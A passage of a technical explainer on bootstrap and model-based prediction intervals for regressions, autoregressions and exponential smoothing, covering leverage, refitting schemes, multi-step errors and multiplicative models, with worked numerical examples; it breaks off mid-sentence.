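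The fitted value at any point has a variance of σ²*h*. At a data point used in the fit, the fitted value also moves with that point's own noise, and the covariance between the two is σ²*h* as well. This gives two different variances:

- The residual at a data point has variance σ² + σ²*h* − 2σ²*h* = σ²(1 − *h*), because the fit has absorbed part of the noise.
- The forecast error at a new point has variance σ² + σ²*h* = σ²(1 + *h*), because the fit can't have absorbed noise that hadn't happened yet.

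The same formula gives *h* for a new point, using that point's predictor values. This *h* grows as those values move away from the ones in the data, and it can exceed 1.

With 20 observations and 5 parameters, the average leverage is 0.25. At a new point with that leverage, the forecast error's standard deviation is √(1.25/0.75), or about 1.29 times the residual's. If the noise is normal, a 90% interval made from the residuals' quantiles then covers only about 80% of outcomes. With 200 observations, the ratio falls to 1.03 and the undercoverage almost disappears. Chatfield's *Prediction intervals* gives a similar rule of thumb that parameter uncertainty can matter below about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and long horizons.

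More data help only if the number of parameters stays fixed. A regression with 500 parameters and 2,000 observations has the same average leverage of 0.25 and the same ratio of 1.29. *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (2016) discusses this case, in which the usual residual bootstrap fails because the distribution of the residuals does not converge to the true noise distribution.

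### Holding the parameters fixed

The simplest procedure treats the fitted model as if it were the true one. The forecaster subtracts the mean from the residuals, then simulates paths from the latest observations, adding a randomly drawn residual at each step, as in the forecasting textbook's Dow Jones example. One period ahead, this is the additive scheme with residuals in place of out-of-sample errors. The procedure captures only the noise. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, describe a version that Cao and colleagues published in 1997 for autoregressions, which forecast a series from its own latest values. This version is fast but leaves out parameter uncertainty.

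That omission has little effect in a long series. Ashouri, Phoa and Cremona (2023), in *Analyzing Taiwanese traffic patterns on consecutive holidays through forecast reconciliation*, fit regressions to hourly traffic counts and flag an hour as an anomaly when traffic exceeds the upper limit of a bootstrap interval. Each series has 20,424 observations, so even a regression with 100 coefficients would have an average leverage below 0.005, and its forecast errors would be only about half a percent larger than its residuals.

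### Refitting the model to simulated data

In 1985 Stine proposed a bootstrap for regression that includes parameter uncertainty. It creates alternative data sets, refits the model to each and records how far the refitted forecasts miss. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, set out the steps:

1. Fit the regression, compute the residuals and subtract their mean.
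2. Draw *n* residuals with replacement and add them to the *n* fitted values. The result is a simulated data set with the original predictor values.
3. Refit the regression to the simulated data and forecast the new point from the refitted coefficients.
4. Simulate an outcome for the new point by adding one more drawn residual to the original forecast.
5. Record the simulated outcome minus the simulated forecast. Statisticians call this difference the predictive root.
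6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The 90th percentile of the absolute differences is the margin on each side of the original forecast for a 90% interval.

Like a real forecast error, each recorded difference contains new noise and an error in the coefficients. But the resampled residuals are still too small. With 20 observations and 5 parameters, the simulated differences have a variance of 0.75σ² × 1.25, or about 0.94σ², instead of 1.25σ². The interval is therefore about 13% too narrow.

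The pairs bootstrap creates alternative data sets by drawing whole cases, each outcome together with its predictors. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025), on regressions used in chemistry, compares a new method with both the pairs and residual bootstraps. Drawing residuals can move noise from any point to any other, so it is valid only if the noise has the same distribution at every point. Drawing pairs doesn't require this because large noise stays at the points where it occurred.

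Even after a perfect correction for residual size, an interval's coverage given the forecaster's one data set may be above or below its average over all data sets. Zhang and Politis prove that for large samples the residual bootstrap gives less than the nominal coverage on about half of all data sets.

They illustrate the cause with normal noise of known variance, where an exact formula gives exactly the right average coverage. The interval has at least its nominal coverage when the squared error in the estimated forecast is no larger than its average, σ²*h*. For a normal error, this happens on about 68% of data sets. Widening the interval raises this share. With 100 observations, 5 parameters and average leverage, increasing the margin of a 95% interval from 2.01σ to 2.09σ raises the share from 68% to about 90%.

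### Autoregressions and the backward recursion

In an autoregression, the latest observations are the predictors of the next value, so the effect of a wrong coefficient depends on where they lie. In a first-order autoregression, the expected next value is the mean plus φ times the latest value's distance from the mean. An error in φ therefore doesn't affect the forecast if the latest value equals the mean, and its effect grows with the distance. If the latest value is *k* standard deviations from the mean and the series has *T* observations, the uncertainty about φ adds about *k*²σ²/*T* to the forecast-error variance, where σ² is the noise variance. With 50 observations and a latest value three standard deviations from the mean, the forecast error's standard deviation is about 9% larger than the noise's.

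This quantity is equivalent to the regression's leverage. A bootstrap must forecast from the latest observed values to reproduce it, but a series simulated forward from the past ends at different values each time.

Thombs and Schucany solved this in 1990 by running the simulation backwards. A stationary autoregression has the same correlations in both directions of time, so a linear equation with the same coefficients also predicts each value from the ones that follow it. Their procedure for an autoregression of order *p* is:

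1. Fit the forward and the backward equation and compute the residuals of each.
2. Fix the last *p* values of a simulated series at the real last *p* values.
3. Generate the earlier values one at a time, going back in time, from the backward equation plus drawn backward residuals.
4. Refit the forward equation to the simulated series.
5. Simulate the future from the real last *p* values, using the refitted coefficients and drawn forward residuals.
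6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 and take percentiles.

The interval captures noise and parameter uncertainty, and every simulated past leads to the present that the forecaster actually observed.

The problem is that step 3 draws backward residuals at random. These residuals are uncorrelated, but unless the noise is normal they are usually not independent, so random drawing produces series that the process could never generate. In an extreme example, each value is half the previous one plus either 0 or ½, decided by a coin toss, so all values lie between 0 and 1. If the present value is 0.4, the toss must have given 0 and the previous value must have been 0.8. The backward equation predicts 0.45, so the residual is always +0.35. If the present value is 0.6, the residual is always −0.35. Because random drawing doesn't preserve this link, it can pair a residual of +0.4 with a present value of 0.9, which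 makes the previous value 1.1, outside the possible range.

*Bootstrapping forecast intervals* (1994) used a method that produces independent backward residuals and found that it changed the intervals. Pascual and colleagues object more broadly that many models have no usable backward form. GARCH models, in which recent shocks determine the size of the next one, have none. Models with moving-average terms, which depend on past shocks, would require fixing the whole sample instead of the last few values.

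### Simulating forwards

Pascual and colleagues avoid the backward recursion by fixing the last values only in the step that needs them:

1. Fit the model, compute the residuals, centre them and enlarge them slightly.
2. Generate a simulated series forwards from some starting values with drawn residuals, letting it end wherever it ends, and refit the model to it.
3. Simulate the future with the refitted coefficients and drawn residuals, starting from the real last *p* values.
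4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Take percentiles of the simulated future values.

Step 1 enlarges the residuals, as Stine suggested in 1987, to offset part of the shrinkage that fitting causes. It multiplies each residual by √((*T* − *p*)/(*T* − 2*p*)). With four lags, this factor is 1.11 for 25 observations and 1.01 for 200.

Because steps 2 and 3 are separate, the method works for any model that can be simulated forwards. For a series with a unit root, which drifts without returning to a fixed mean, the forecaster estimates the parameters from the differences and simulates the original series. If the model has moving-average terms, step 3 fixes the latest estimated shocks as well as the latest values. Pascual and colleagues prove that the distribution of simulated values converges to the true distribution as the series grows, if the model has the right form and the noise does not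 have extremely heavy tails. The Lee–Scholtes theorem for out-of-sample errors does not require the model to have the right form.

Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, also simulate the series forwards, but with the original coefficients. They then forecast each simulated future with the refitted coefficients and add percentiles of the differences to the real forecast. These differences are the predictive roots of the regression procedure. The two methods give the same interval in large samples but can differ in small ones, because least squares tends to underestimate how persistent a series is.

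In a first-order autoregression with an estimated mean, the estimate of φ is too low by roughly (1 + 3φ)/*T* on average. With φ = 0.9 and *T* = 50 observations, it averages about 0.83. If the latest value is 10 above the mean, the best forecast is 9 above it, but the fitted model gives 8.3. Refitting the model to series simulated from it lowers the coefficient again, to an average of about 0.76. Percentiles of futures simulated with the refitted coefficients centre on 7.6, which doubles the bias. The predictive-root method adds differences averaging +0.7 to the forecast of 8.3, which moves the centre back to about 9.

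Another remedy is to correct the coefficient before simulating. Clements and Kim's *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series* tested three such corrections on highly persistent series, and all of them improved on the uncorrected bootstrap. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero's R package, *Prediction Intervals for Quantile Autoregression*, offers both the percentile and predictive-root versions.

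### Leave-one-out residuals

Enlarging the residuals by a common factor is a rough repair. Pan and Politis, in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions*, replace them with what they call predictive residuals:

1. Leave out one observation, refit the model to the rest and record the error at the missing point.
2. Do this for every observation in turn and subtract the mean of the recorded errors.
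3. Draw from these errors wherever a bootstrap would draw from the residuals.

Linear regression requires no refitting, because the leave-one-out error equals the residual divided by 1 − *h*. This error has variance σ²/(1 − *h*), slightly more than the variance of the forecast error at a new point with the same leverage, because the leave-one-out fit uses one fewer observation.

The leverage formulas show how these choices combine. The table uses 20 observations and 5 parameters, with a leverage of 0.25 at every point, including the new one, so the true standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.12σ. The coverages assume normal noise and interval limits at the exact quantiles.

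| Errors resampled | Parameters | Simulated standard deviation | Coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | Fixed | 0.87σ | 80% |
| Residuals | Refitted | 0.97σ | 85% |
| Residuals ÷ √(1 − *h*) | Fixed | 1.00σ | 86% |
| Residuals ÷ √(1 − *h*) | Refitted | 1.12σ | 90% |
| Leave-one-out errors | Fixed | 1.15σ | 91% |
| Leave-one-out errors | Refitted | 1.29σ | 94% |

The last row counts parameter uncertainty twice, because leave-one-out errors already include the estimation error from fitting to 19 observations. Wu and Politis still recommend the combination for small samples. Some extra width is useful there because 20 errors give poor estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles, which the table doesn't account for.

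Leave-one-out prediction intervals do not need a refitting bootstrap. *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* finds that they keep their coverage in large samples even when the number of parameters grows with the number of observations. In *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, Heskes (1996) applied related ideas to neural networks. He trained an ensemble of networks on bootstrap copies of the data, used the variation among their predictions to measure the uncertainty of the fit, and estimated the noise from validation cases instead of training cases.

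For a time series, a leave-one-out error differs from a true forecast error because the refitted model uses data from after the missing date as well as before it. Wu and Politis remove only a single point from the scatter plot of values against their predecessors. If the behaviour of the series has been drifting, the later data help the fit, but a real forecast would not have them.

### Drawing from a fitted distribution

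A parametric bootstrap follows the same steps as the refitting procedures, but draws the noise from a fitted distribution, such as a normal with the estimated variance. Its main advantage is in the tails, because a fitted normal distribution can produce a larger shock than resampling twenty residuals ever could.

A normal interval assumes that the noise is normally distributed. Suppose the noise is instead exponential with a standard deviation of 1, shifted to have mean zero, so that it is never below −1. A normal 90% interval runs from −1.64 to +1.64 around the forecast, so the outcome never falls below it and lands above it 7.1% of the time, instead of the intended 5% on each side. Average coverage is 92.9%, which doesn't reveal this imbalance. The 5% and 95% quantiles of the noise itself are −0.95 and +2.00, which give a narrower interval with the right probability in each tail.

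*Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts* (2002) found that the standard normal-theory formula for regression prediction intervals fails badly with non-normal noise, and that the failure gets worse as the sample grows. One reason is that errors in the estimated coefficients are close to normal, because they average many noise terms. As the sample grows, these errors shrink toward zero, and the forecast error takes on the non-normal shape of the new observation's noise. Chernick (2008), in *Bootstrap Methods*, gives non-normal noise as the main reason to bootstrap a regression.

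### Noise of unequal size

All the procedures so far can assign a residual from any data point to any other. If the noise is larger at some points than at others, this misrepresents the noise in both the simulated past and the simulated future.

The wild bootstrap, which Randahl and colleagues list beside the residual and parametric versions, keeps each residual at its own data point and multiplies it by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, for instance +1 or −1 with equal probability. Large residuals in the simulated past therefore stay where the noise is large.

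For example, a shop might record sales on ten quiet days and ten busy days, with noise standard deviations of 5 and 20. Its model estimates one average for each kind of day, and the standard errors of these averages are 1.6 and 6.3. Resampling the pooled residuals gives 4.6 for both, while the wild bootstrap gets each about right. But the forecast error for a new busy day has a standard deviation of 21, almost all of it from that day's own noise. The wild bootstrap has no residual for a day that hasn't been observed, so the forecaster still has to decide how large the noise will be.

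Studentized residuals supply that decision. In the simplest kind, each residual is divided by √(1 − *h*), as in the table, which removes only the differences that leverage causes. A fuller kind also divides by an estimate of the noise's local size. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* does this for series in which both the expected next value and the size of the noise depend on the latest value:

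1. Estimate a curve for the expected next value and another for the typical size of the noise, each as a function of the latest value.
2. Divide each error by the estimated size at its point, and centre the results.
3. To simulate the next value, draw one of these standardized errors, multiply it by the estimated size at the present value and add it to the forecast.
4. Repeat and take percentiles, refitting both curves to simulated series if the interval should also include the uncertainty about the curves.

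The estimated size must stay at or above a small positive limit, because dividing an ordinary error by a number near zero would make it enormous. The multiplicative scheme has the same weakness when past forecasts are close to zero.

### Multiplicative error models

For a series that can't be negative, such as trading volume or the volatility of a share index, a forecaster can build the ratio into the model. A multiplicative error model writes each value as

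*Z* = Ψ × ε

where Ψ is the expected value given the past and ε is independent noise that is never negative and averages 1. In the most common version, Ψ depends on the previous value and the previous expectation. With Ψ = 2 + 0.3 × (previous value) + 0.5 × (previous expectation), a previous value of 20 and a previous expectation of 12 give an expected value of 14. A noise term of 0.8 then produces 11.2, and one of 1.5 produces 21.

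The residual in such a model is the actual value divided by the fitted value, the same ratio that the multiplicative scheme resamples. Perera and Silvapulle (2021), in *Bootstrap based probability forecasting in multiplicative error models*, give this procedure:

1. Estimate the equation for Ψ by a method that stays reliable whatever the shape of the noise.
2. Compute the ratios of actual to fitted value and divide them by their mean, so that they average exactly 1.
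3. Generate a simulated past by multiplying each expected value by a drawn ratio, and discard the early part, which depends on arbitrary starting values.
4. Re-estimate the equation from the simulated past.
5. Simulate the future from the real latest value and its fitted expectation, with the re-estimated equation and newly drawn ratios.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 and take percentiles.

The result includes noise and parameter uncertainty, and no simulated value is negative. Beyond one period, the drawn ratios compound. A parametric variant draws ε from a fitted distribution instead of from the ratios. It is more efficient when that distribution is correct, and forecast better than the ratio version in the S&P 500 volatility example. Because it relies on that distribution, Perera and Silvapulle also developed a test of whether the chosen model fits the data.

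Dividing by the mean in step 2 corresponds to subtracting the mean from additive residuals. This fits the model's assumption that the noise averages 1, but it also removes any evidence of bias, whereas the multiplicative scheme keeps that evidence.

### Residuals or out-of-sample errors

Residual bootstraps estimate the noise and the parameter uncertainty separately, then combine them for each forecast. A new point with a leverage of 1 gets an interval about 1.26 times as wide (√(2/1.25)) as a point with a leverage of 0.25. An autoregression gets a wider interval when the latest value is extreme. A pooled list of out-of-sample errors contains both kinds of uncertainty, but only in their average proportions, so the margins don't change for an unusual predictor.

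A short series also yields more residuals than past forecast errors. With 20 observations and a fitting window of 15, rolling-origin evaluation gives only five one-step-ahead errors. If these errors are exchangeable with the new one, the range from the smallest to the largest has a coverage of only 4/6, or 67%, so a 90% interval requires an assumption about the tails.

Out-of-sample errors give better prediction intervals than residuals when the model is wrong. For example, suppose monthly sales have no random noise and their growth increases by 1/15 of a unit every month. A straight line fitted to the latest 60 months is too high in the middle of the window and too low at the ends, so the residuals run from −10 to +19 units. The forecast for a year ahead is about 47 units too low. A bootstrap that resamples the residuals treats the curvature as random noise and puts the upper 90% limit less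 than 20 units above the forecast.

The rolling-origin errors include the model's bias. With ten years of data, the forecaster has 49 errors at a horizon of twelve months, and every one is about +47 units. Adding them to the new forecast corrects the bias as long as growth keeps accelerating in the same way. If the acceleration stops, intervals built from these errors will be misplaced too.

Chatfield regards this kind of mistake as more important than parameter uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while the effects of a wrong model or a changing environment usually do not. He cites a wrong model and a changing environment as reasons why out-of-sample errors tend to have a much larger variance than residuals, and why intervals from theoretical formulas tend to be too narrow.

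Randahl and colleagues hold out a single block of data to compute the errors. This compromise requires one fit instead of many, and the errors include the effects of a wrong model. But the model is fitted to less data, and the errors all come from the same fit.

### Adding or multiplying in both families

A forecaster who resamples residuals instead of out-of-sample errors must still choose between the additive and multiplicative schemes. A model fitted in original units gives errors to add to the forecast, while a model fitted to logarithms, or a multiplicative error model, gives ratios to multiply it by. The coverage calculations for noise that grows with the level also apply here, because they depend on the level at which the errors arose and the level at which the forecaster applies them. Correcting the residuals for leverage does not make up for choosing the wrong scheme, because it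 usually changes the margin by far less than the wrong scheme can.

In the Taiwanese data, traffic rises and falls steeply between day and night, and demand on long holidays is 1.5 to 2 times that of weekdays. Resampling residuals in vehicles per hour gives an empty road at night the same margin as the holiday peak. If the noise grows with traffic, the upper limit will be too low at the peak, and a detector that flags every hour above it will report ordinary holiday congestion as an anomaly.

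The choice between additive and multiplicative errors matters more in a refitting bootstrap than in one that resamples past forecast errors, because the forecaster uses the scheme twice, to simulate alternative pasts and then the future. If noise is proportional to the level but the model adds it in constant units, the simulated pasts vary too little at high levels and too much at low ones. The spread of the refitted coefficients is then wrong, and so is the final margin. A forecaster who works from out-of-sample errors can choose the scheme separately from the model, for example by fitting in original units, recording the ratio of actual value to forecast at each past origin, and multiplying the new forecast by those ratios.

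## Errors several steps ahead

Most plans look more than one period ahead, and a list of one-month errors is not enough for an interval around next year's forecast. A forecaster can get the longer errors in three ways:

- The direct method collects past errors made *h* periods ahead and applies them to the new forecast.
- The chained method simulates the future one period at a time, using a drawn one-period error at each step.
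- The scaled method builds an interval from one-period errors and widens it by a factor taken from the forecasting model.

The differences are easy to see in simple exponential smoothing. This method estimates the series' current level, ℓ, and forecasts that value for every future period. After each observation, it moves the level by a fraction α of the latest error. If the forecast is 100, the actual value is 110 and α is 0.3, the new level is 103. When α = 1, the forecast is always the latest value, which is the best forecast for a random walk, a series whose changes are independent and average zero.

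Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be the one-period errors over the next *h* periods. Each of the first *h* − 1 errors moves the level by α times its size, and the last one counts in full. The error of a forecast made *h* periods ahead is therefore

*e*ₕ + α(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₕ₋₁)

If the one-period errors are independent with variance σ², this sum has variance

σ²[1 + (*h* − 1)α²]

Chatfield's *Prediction intervals* gives the same formula and warns against the popular shortcut of using *h*σ² as the variance, which is correct only for a random walk. With α = 0.3, the standard deviation ten periods ahead is 1.35σ, while the shortcut gives 3.16σ.

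### The direct method

The direct method uses past errors measured at the horizon being forecast, so it needs no assumption about how errors build up. However, its list of errors is shorter and less informative. With 120 observations and a fitting window of 30, the formula *n* − *w* − *h* + 1 gives 90 errors one period ahead and 81 ten periods ahead.

The 81 errors also cover overlapping periods. The errors of a forecast made in January for November and one made in February for December both include the effects of unforeseen events from March to November. Even the best possible forecasts therefore have correlated errors when their origins are fewer than *h* periods apart.

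For a random walk, two successive ten-period errors share nine of their ten changes, so their correlation is 0.9. The 81 errors therefore estimate the average error only about as precisely as 8 independent ones would. Their standard deviation is also imprecise, typically off by about 20%, compared with about 7% for the 90 one-period errors. Less precision is lost when most of each shock fades after one period. For simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.1, the 81 errors are equivalent to about 25 independent ones.

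Chatfield notes that the spread of past errors is unreliable for long horizons and short series, and may not rise steadily with the horizon. He suggests averaging the spreads of neighbouring horizons. Lee and Scholtes found the direct method fairly robust for up to ten steps when the series had more than 120 observations.

### The chained method

The chained method simulates future paths as in the forecasting textbook's Dow Jones example. In additive smoothing, each step draws an error *e*, adds it to the level to get the simulated value, then adds α*e* to the level to update it. In multiplicative smoothing, each step draws a relative error ε, multiplies the level by 1 + ε to get the simulated value, then multiplies the level by 1 + αε to update it.

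This method uses the longer list of one-period errors, which don't overlap. However, it assumes that the model correctly describes how a shock carries forward and that the errors are independent.

Suppose a series is a random walk whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster forecasts it by exponential smoothing with α = 0.5. The smoothed level lags behind the series, so one positive error tends to follow another. The one-month errors have a standard deviation of 1.15. Drawing ten of these errors independently and chaining them gives a standard deviation of 2.08 for the ten-month error, but the true figure is 3.21. If the changes are normal, a nominal 90% interval built this way covers only about 71% of outcomes. Chatfield therefore recommends the variance formula for exponential smoothing only when the one-period errors show no obvious autocorrelation.

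Drawing the errors in blocks solves this problem. If the forecaster draws ten consecutive errors and keeps their order, the sum *e*ₕ + α(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₕ₋₁) is exactly the error of a ten-month forecast made at that point in the past, as long as α stays the same. So for additive smoothing, the chained method with full blocks is the same as the direct method. Independent draws add information only by assuming that the order of the errors doesn't matter.

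Shorter blocks are a compromise between the two. Victoria's Economic Bulletin draws three consecutive monthly residuals together when it combines monthly models with a quarterly one. If sales fell in every month of the quarter it draws, the simulated quarter has the same run of bad months. The Bulletin also draws all the models' residuals from the same dates, which preserves their correlation.

### The scaled method

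Zaborowski and colleagues take the shape of the forecast distribution from one-period errors and its spread at each horizon from the forecasting model. Let *q*ₚ be the quantile with probability *p* that one gets by adding the one-period errors to the forecast for horizon *h*. The scaled quantile is

*q*₀.₅ + (*q*ₚ − *q*₀.₅) × *s*ₕ / *s*

Here *q*₀.₅ is the median and *s*ₕ is the model's own standard deviation for an error *h* periods ahead. The divisor *s* depends on the source of the errors:

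- For in-sample residuals, *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals. The interval is then slightly wider than the raw residuals imply even one period ahead, because *s*₁ includes a correction for the number of estimated parameters.
- For out-of-sample errors, *s* is the model's standard deviation one period ahead, so the formula changes nothing at *h* = 1.

In the worked example, the ten errors have a median of 0, and the interval for a one-period forecast of 400 is 370 to 420. With α = 0.5 and a horizon of ten periods, *s*ₕ/*s* is √3.25, or 1.80, which widens the interval to 346 to 436.

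The method uses one list of errors for every horizon. For forecasts from month 312 of their series, Zaborowski and colleagues could use 240 out-of-sample errors at each of twelve horizons. On average, this gave slightly better forecast distributions than the models' usual normal ones.

The scaled method has the same weakness as independent chaining, because the model determines how fast the spread grows. In the random-walk example with α = 0.5, it also gives a standard deviation of 2.08 instead of 3.21.

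The scaled method can also correct for less bias than the other two methods. Suppose a series falls by 5 units every month and the forecaster uses simple smoothing with α = 0.5. The forecasts are 10 units too high one month ahead and 55 units too high ten months ahead. At ten months, the direct method records errors of −55, and the chained method gives −10 − 0.5 × 9 × 10 = −55. The scaled method keeps the median error at its one-month value of −10, so it corrects for only 10 of the 55 units.

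A chained error is a sum of many draws, so its distribution becomes more symmetric as the horizon grows. With α = 0.5, its skewness after ten steps is 36% of the skewness of the one-period errors. The scaled method keeps all of the skewness at every horizon, which is too much if the errors are independent.

### Additive and multiplicative smoothing at twice the level

Simple exponential smoothing has an additive and a multiplicative version. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* says that they give identical point forecasts for the same α but different prediction intervals. A forecaster therefore can't choose between them by comparing the accuracy of point forecasts made with the same α.

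In the multiplicative version, σ is the standard deviation of the relative error, so σ = 0.1 means 10% of the level. The variance *h* periods ahead follows in three steps:

1. The future value is ℓ times *h* − 1 factors of the form 1 + αε and a last factor of 1 + ε. Each factor averages 1, so the mean is ℓ.
2. The average square of 1 + αε is 1 + α²σ², and that of 1 + ε is 1 + σ². The errors are independent, so these averages multiply.
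3. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance.

ℓ²[(1 + α²σ²)^(*h*−1) (1 + σ²) − 1]

*Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, a chapter of Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder's 2008 book on exponential smoothing, gives both variance formulas. Only the multiplicative formula includes the level ℓ. The table shows the standard deviations for α = 0.3, with noise of 10 units in the additive model and 10% in the multiplicative one.

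| Horizon | Additive, any level | Multiplicative, level 100 | Multiplicative, level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 27.0 |
| 52 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 47.9 |

At a level of 100, the two models are almost indistinguishable even 52 weeks ahead. At 200, the multiplicative standard deviation is twice the additive one at every horizon. So if the noise is proportional to the level, an additive 90% interval at twice the usual level covers about 59% of outcomes at each of these horizons, the same as one period ahead.

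The intervals widen much faster if the model also updates an estimate of the trend by a fraction β of each error. An error today then changes the forecast for *j* periods later by α + β*j* times that error. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the additive standard deviation ten periods ahead is 27 units, compared with 13.5 without a trend. For long horizons the variance grows with the cube of *h*.

### Compounding

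Equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel when ratios are multiplied over several steps, whereas equal rises and falls do cancel when errors are added. Suppose each step multiplies a value by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the mean never changes. But a rise and a fall together multiply the value by 0.96, so equal numbers of each leave it lower than it started.

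After 100 steps, the median path has 50 rises and 50 falls, so it ends at 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of its starting value. Only about 14% of paths end above their starting value, but a few very high ones keep the mean at 100% of the start. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.5% and 333% of the start.

If each step instead adds or subtracts 20% of the starting value, the median stays at that value. The same percentiles are then −220% and 420% of it, and the lower one is impossible because sales cannot be negative.

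The example corresponds to α = 1. With α = 0.3 and the same noise, each error moves the level by only 6%, and the median level after 100 steps is about 83.5% of the start. When the noise is small, compounding barely matters at ordinary horizons. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* fits a multiplicative model with σ = 3.5% to a French company's quarterly exports. Its normal intervals for three years ahead, calculated from the variance formula, are close to the percentiles of 20,000 simulated paths.

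Bias also compounds. If the recorded ratios average 1.02, they raise the mean of a one-month forecast by only 2%, but under a random-walk model, twelve monthly steps raise it by 27%.

### Drift to zero

Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, prove a stronger result than the median's decline in the compounding example. In multiplicative simple smoothing, almost every path converges to zero whenever there is some noise and the error distribution keeps the factors positive with an average of exactly 1.

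The proof uses a theorem by Kakutani about products of independent positive factors that each average 1. If the product of the factors' average square roots tends to zero as more factors are included, the product of the factors converges to zero with probability 1. The level in multiplicative smoothing is such a product, with factors of 1 + αε. Because these factors vary around an average of 1, their average square root is less than 1. For factors of 1.2 and 0.8 it is 0.995, and multiplying 0.995 by itself repeatedly gives a product that tends to zero.

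The convergence can be slow. Akram and colleagues simulated three series of 2,000 periods with α = 0.3 and σ = 0.3, and all three tended to decay towards zero. With these values the median level halves about every 170 periods, which is more than three years of weekly data. The decay therefore has little effect on a forecast of next month, but it matters a great deal in a long simulation.

### Infinite variances

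Models that mix additive errors with multiplicative parts have a different problem. In one of them, the forecast is the level ℓ times a growth factor *b*, and each error *e* changes *b* by β*e*/ℓ. If the errors are normal, the level has some probability, however small, of being close to zero, and dividing by it makes the change in *b* enormous. The change behaves like the ratio of two normal variables, which has an undefined mean and infinite variance.

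Akram and colleagues show that the forecast variance is infinite from the third period onwards in eight exponential smoothing models with multiplicative trends. In three models with additive errors and multiplicative seasonality, it is infinite from *m* + 2 periods ahead, where *m* is the number of periods in a year (14 months ahead for monthly data). Hyndman and Akram (2017), in *Some nonlinear exponential smoothing models are unstable*, identify the same eleven models among the 30 in the standard framework.

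If the variance is infinite, so is *s*ₕ, which rules out the scaled method in principle. Percentiles from chained paths still exist, and *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* notes that infinite variance usually has no practical effect at short or medium horizons. Resampled errors come from a finite list, so they can't produce an infinite variance unless a path hits a level of exactly zero, but a path that passes near zero can still grow extremely large.

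### Remedies

Akram and colleagues examine several changes to the models:

- A lognormal or gamma distribution for the ratio of actual to forecast makes negative values impossible. It doesn't stop the drift to zero if the ratio still averages 1.
- A modified model multiplies the level by the ratio raised to the power α, instead of by 1 + αε. This is additive smoothing of the logarithm, so every value is positive. With lognormal ratios, the forecast distribution is exactly lognormal at every horizon.
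- The average ratio can differ from 1, which makes it possible to stop the drift.
- A simulation can drop paths that become negative, or replace values below a small positive floor with the floor. They recommend this only when negative values are rare, since frequent ones are a sign that the model is unsuitable.

The comparison of 95% intervals shows when the modified model matters. It uses a level of 100 and a one-period standard deviation of about 32, which is very noisy.

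| α | Horizon | Additive, normal errors | Multiplicative, normal errors | Modified model, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 38 to 162 | 38 to 162 | 52 to 175 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 17 to 183 | 14 to 186 | 37 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −61 to 261 | −88 to 288 | 14 to 326 |

In the last row, the multiplicative model with normal errors gives the widest range of impossible values, so multiplying the errors by the level does not by itself prevent negative values. Akram and colleagues consider normal errors adequate for one-period forecasts but increasingly misleading at longer horizons. They lean towards the lognormal distribution because it is simple to use.

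Ratios need centring before the simulation, which gives the forecaster the same choice as with the lognormal model. Dividing them by their arithmetic mean keeps the mean of a random walk constant but makes the median fall. Dividing them by their geometric mean keeps the median constant but makes the mean rise. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the geometric version gives a mean of 7.7 times the starting value after 100 steps. No centring can hold both constant, so the forecaster has to decide whether the point forecast is meant to be a mean or a median.

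### Intervals that narrow at a seasonal low

Multiplicative Holt-Winters smoothing forecasts by adding the trend to the level and multiplying the result by a seasonal factor, such as 1.2 for a busy quarter or 0.8 for a quiet one. Chatfield and Yar (1991), in *Prediction intervals for multiplicative Holt-Winters*, found that the error variance of these forecasts does not necessarily increase with the horizon. Intervals tend to be wider near a seasonal peak, so they can narrow as the horizon moves from a peak to a low.

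*Prediction Distributions and Intervals* gets the same variance from a model with multiplicative errors for forecasts within the first year. The standard deviation is the seasonal factor times a quantity that grows with the horizon. A quarterly example with a level of 100, growth of 2 per quarter and σ = 0.05 gives these values for the second year:

| Quarters ahead | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as % of mean |
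|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121.0 | 7.5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 100.8 | 6.7 | 6.6% |
| 7 | 136.8 | 9.7 | 7.1% |
| 8 | 92.8 | 7.1 | 7.6% |

Relative uncertainty rises every quarter, but uncertainty in units falls by more than 25% between the seventh and eighth quarters. Direct ratios reproduce this pattern because they are multiplied by the seasonal forecast. Direct additive errors reproduce it only if the forecaster keeps a separate list for each season.

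Yar and Chatfield derived formulas for forecasts with an additive seasonal effect in *Prediction intervals for the Holt-Winters forecasting procedure* (1990). *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* obtains equivalent formulas from a model with additive errors. The forecast variance in that model depends only on the horizon and smoothing weights, so the interval never narrows as the horizon grows.

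Accurate point forecasts don't show which error model is right. *Forecasting models and prediction intervals for the multiplicative Holt–Winters method* (2001) shows that models with constant error variation and models whose error variation changes with trend or season have essentially the same forecast equations.

### Totals over a lead time

A company that reorders stock needs a forecast of total demand until the delivery arrives, a period known as the lead time. The errors in this total are strongly related, because a shock in the first period raises or lowers the level for all the later ones. In additive simple smoothing, a shock with *j* periods of the lead time still to come counts 1 + *j*α times in the total. Adding the squares gives a variance of

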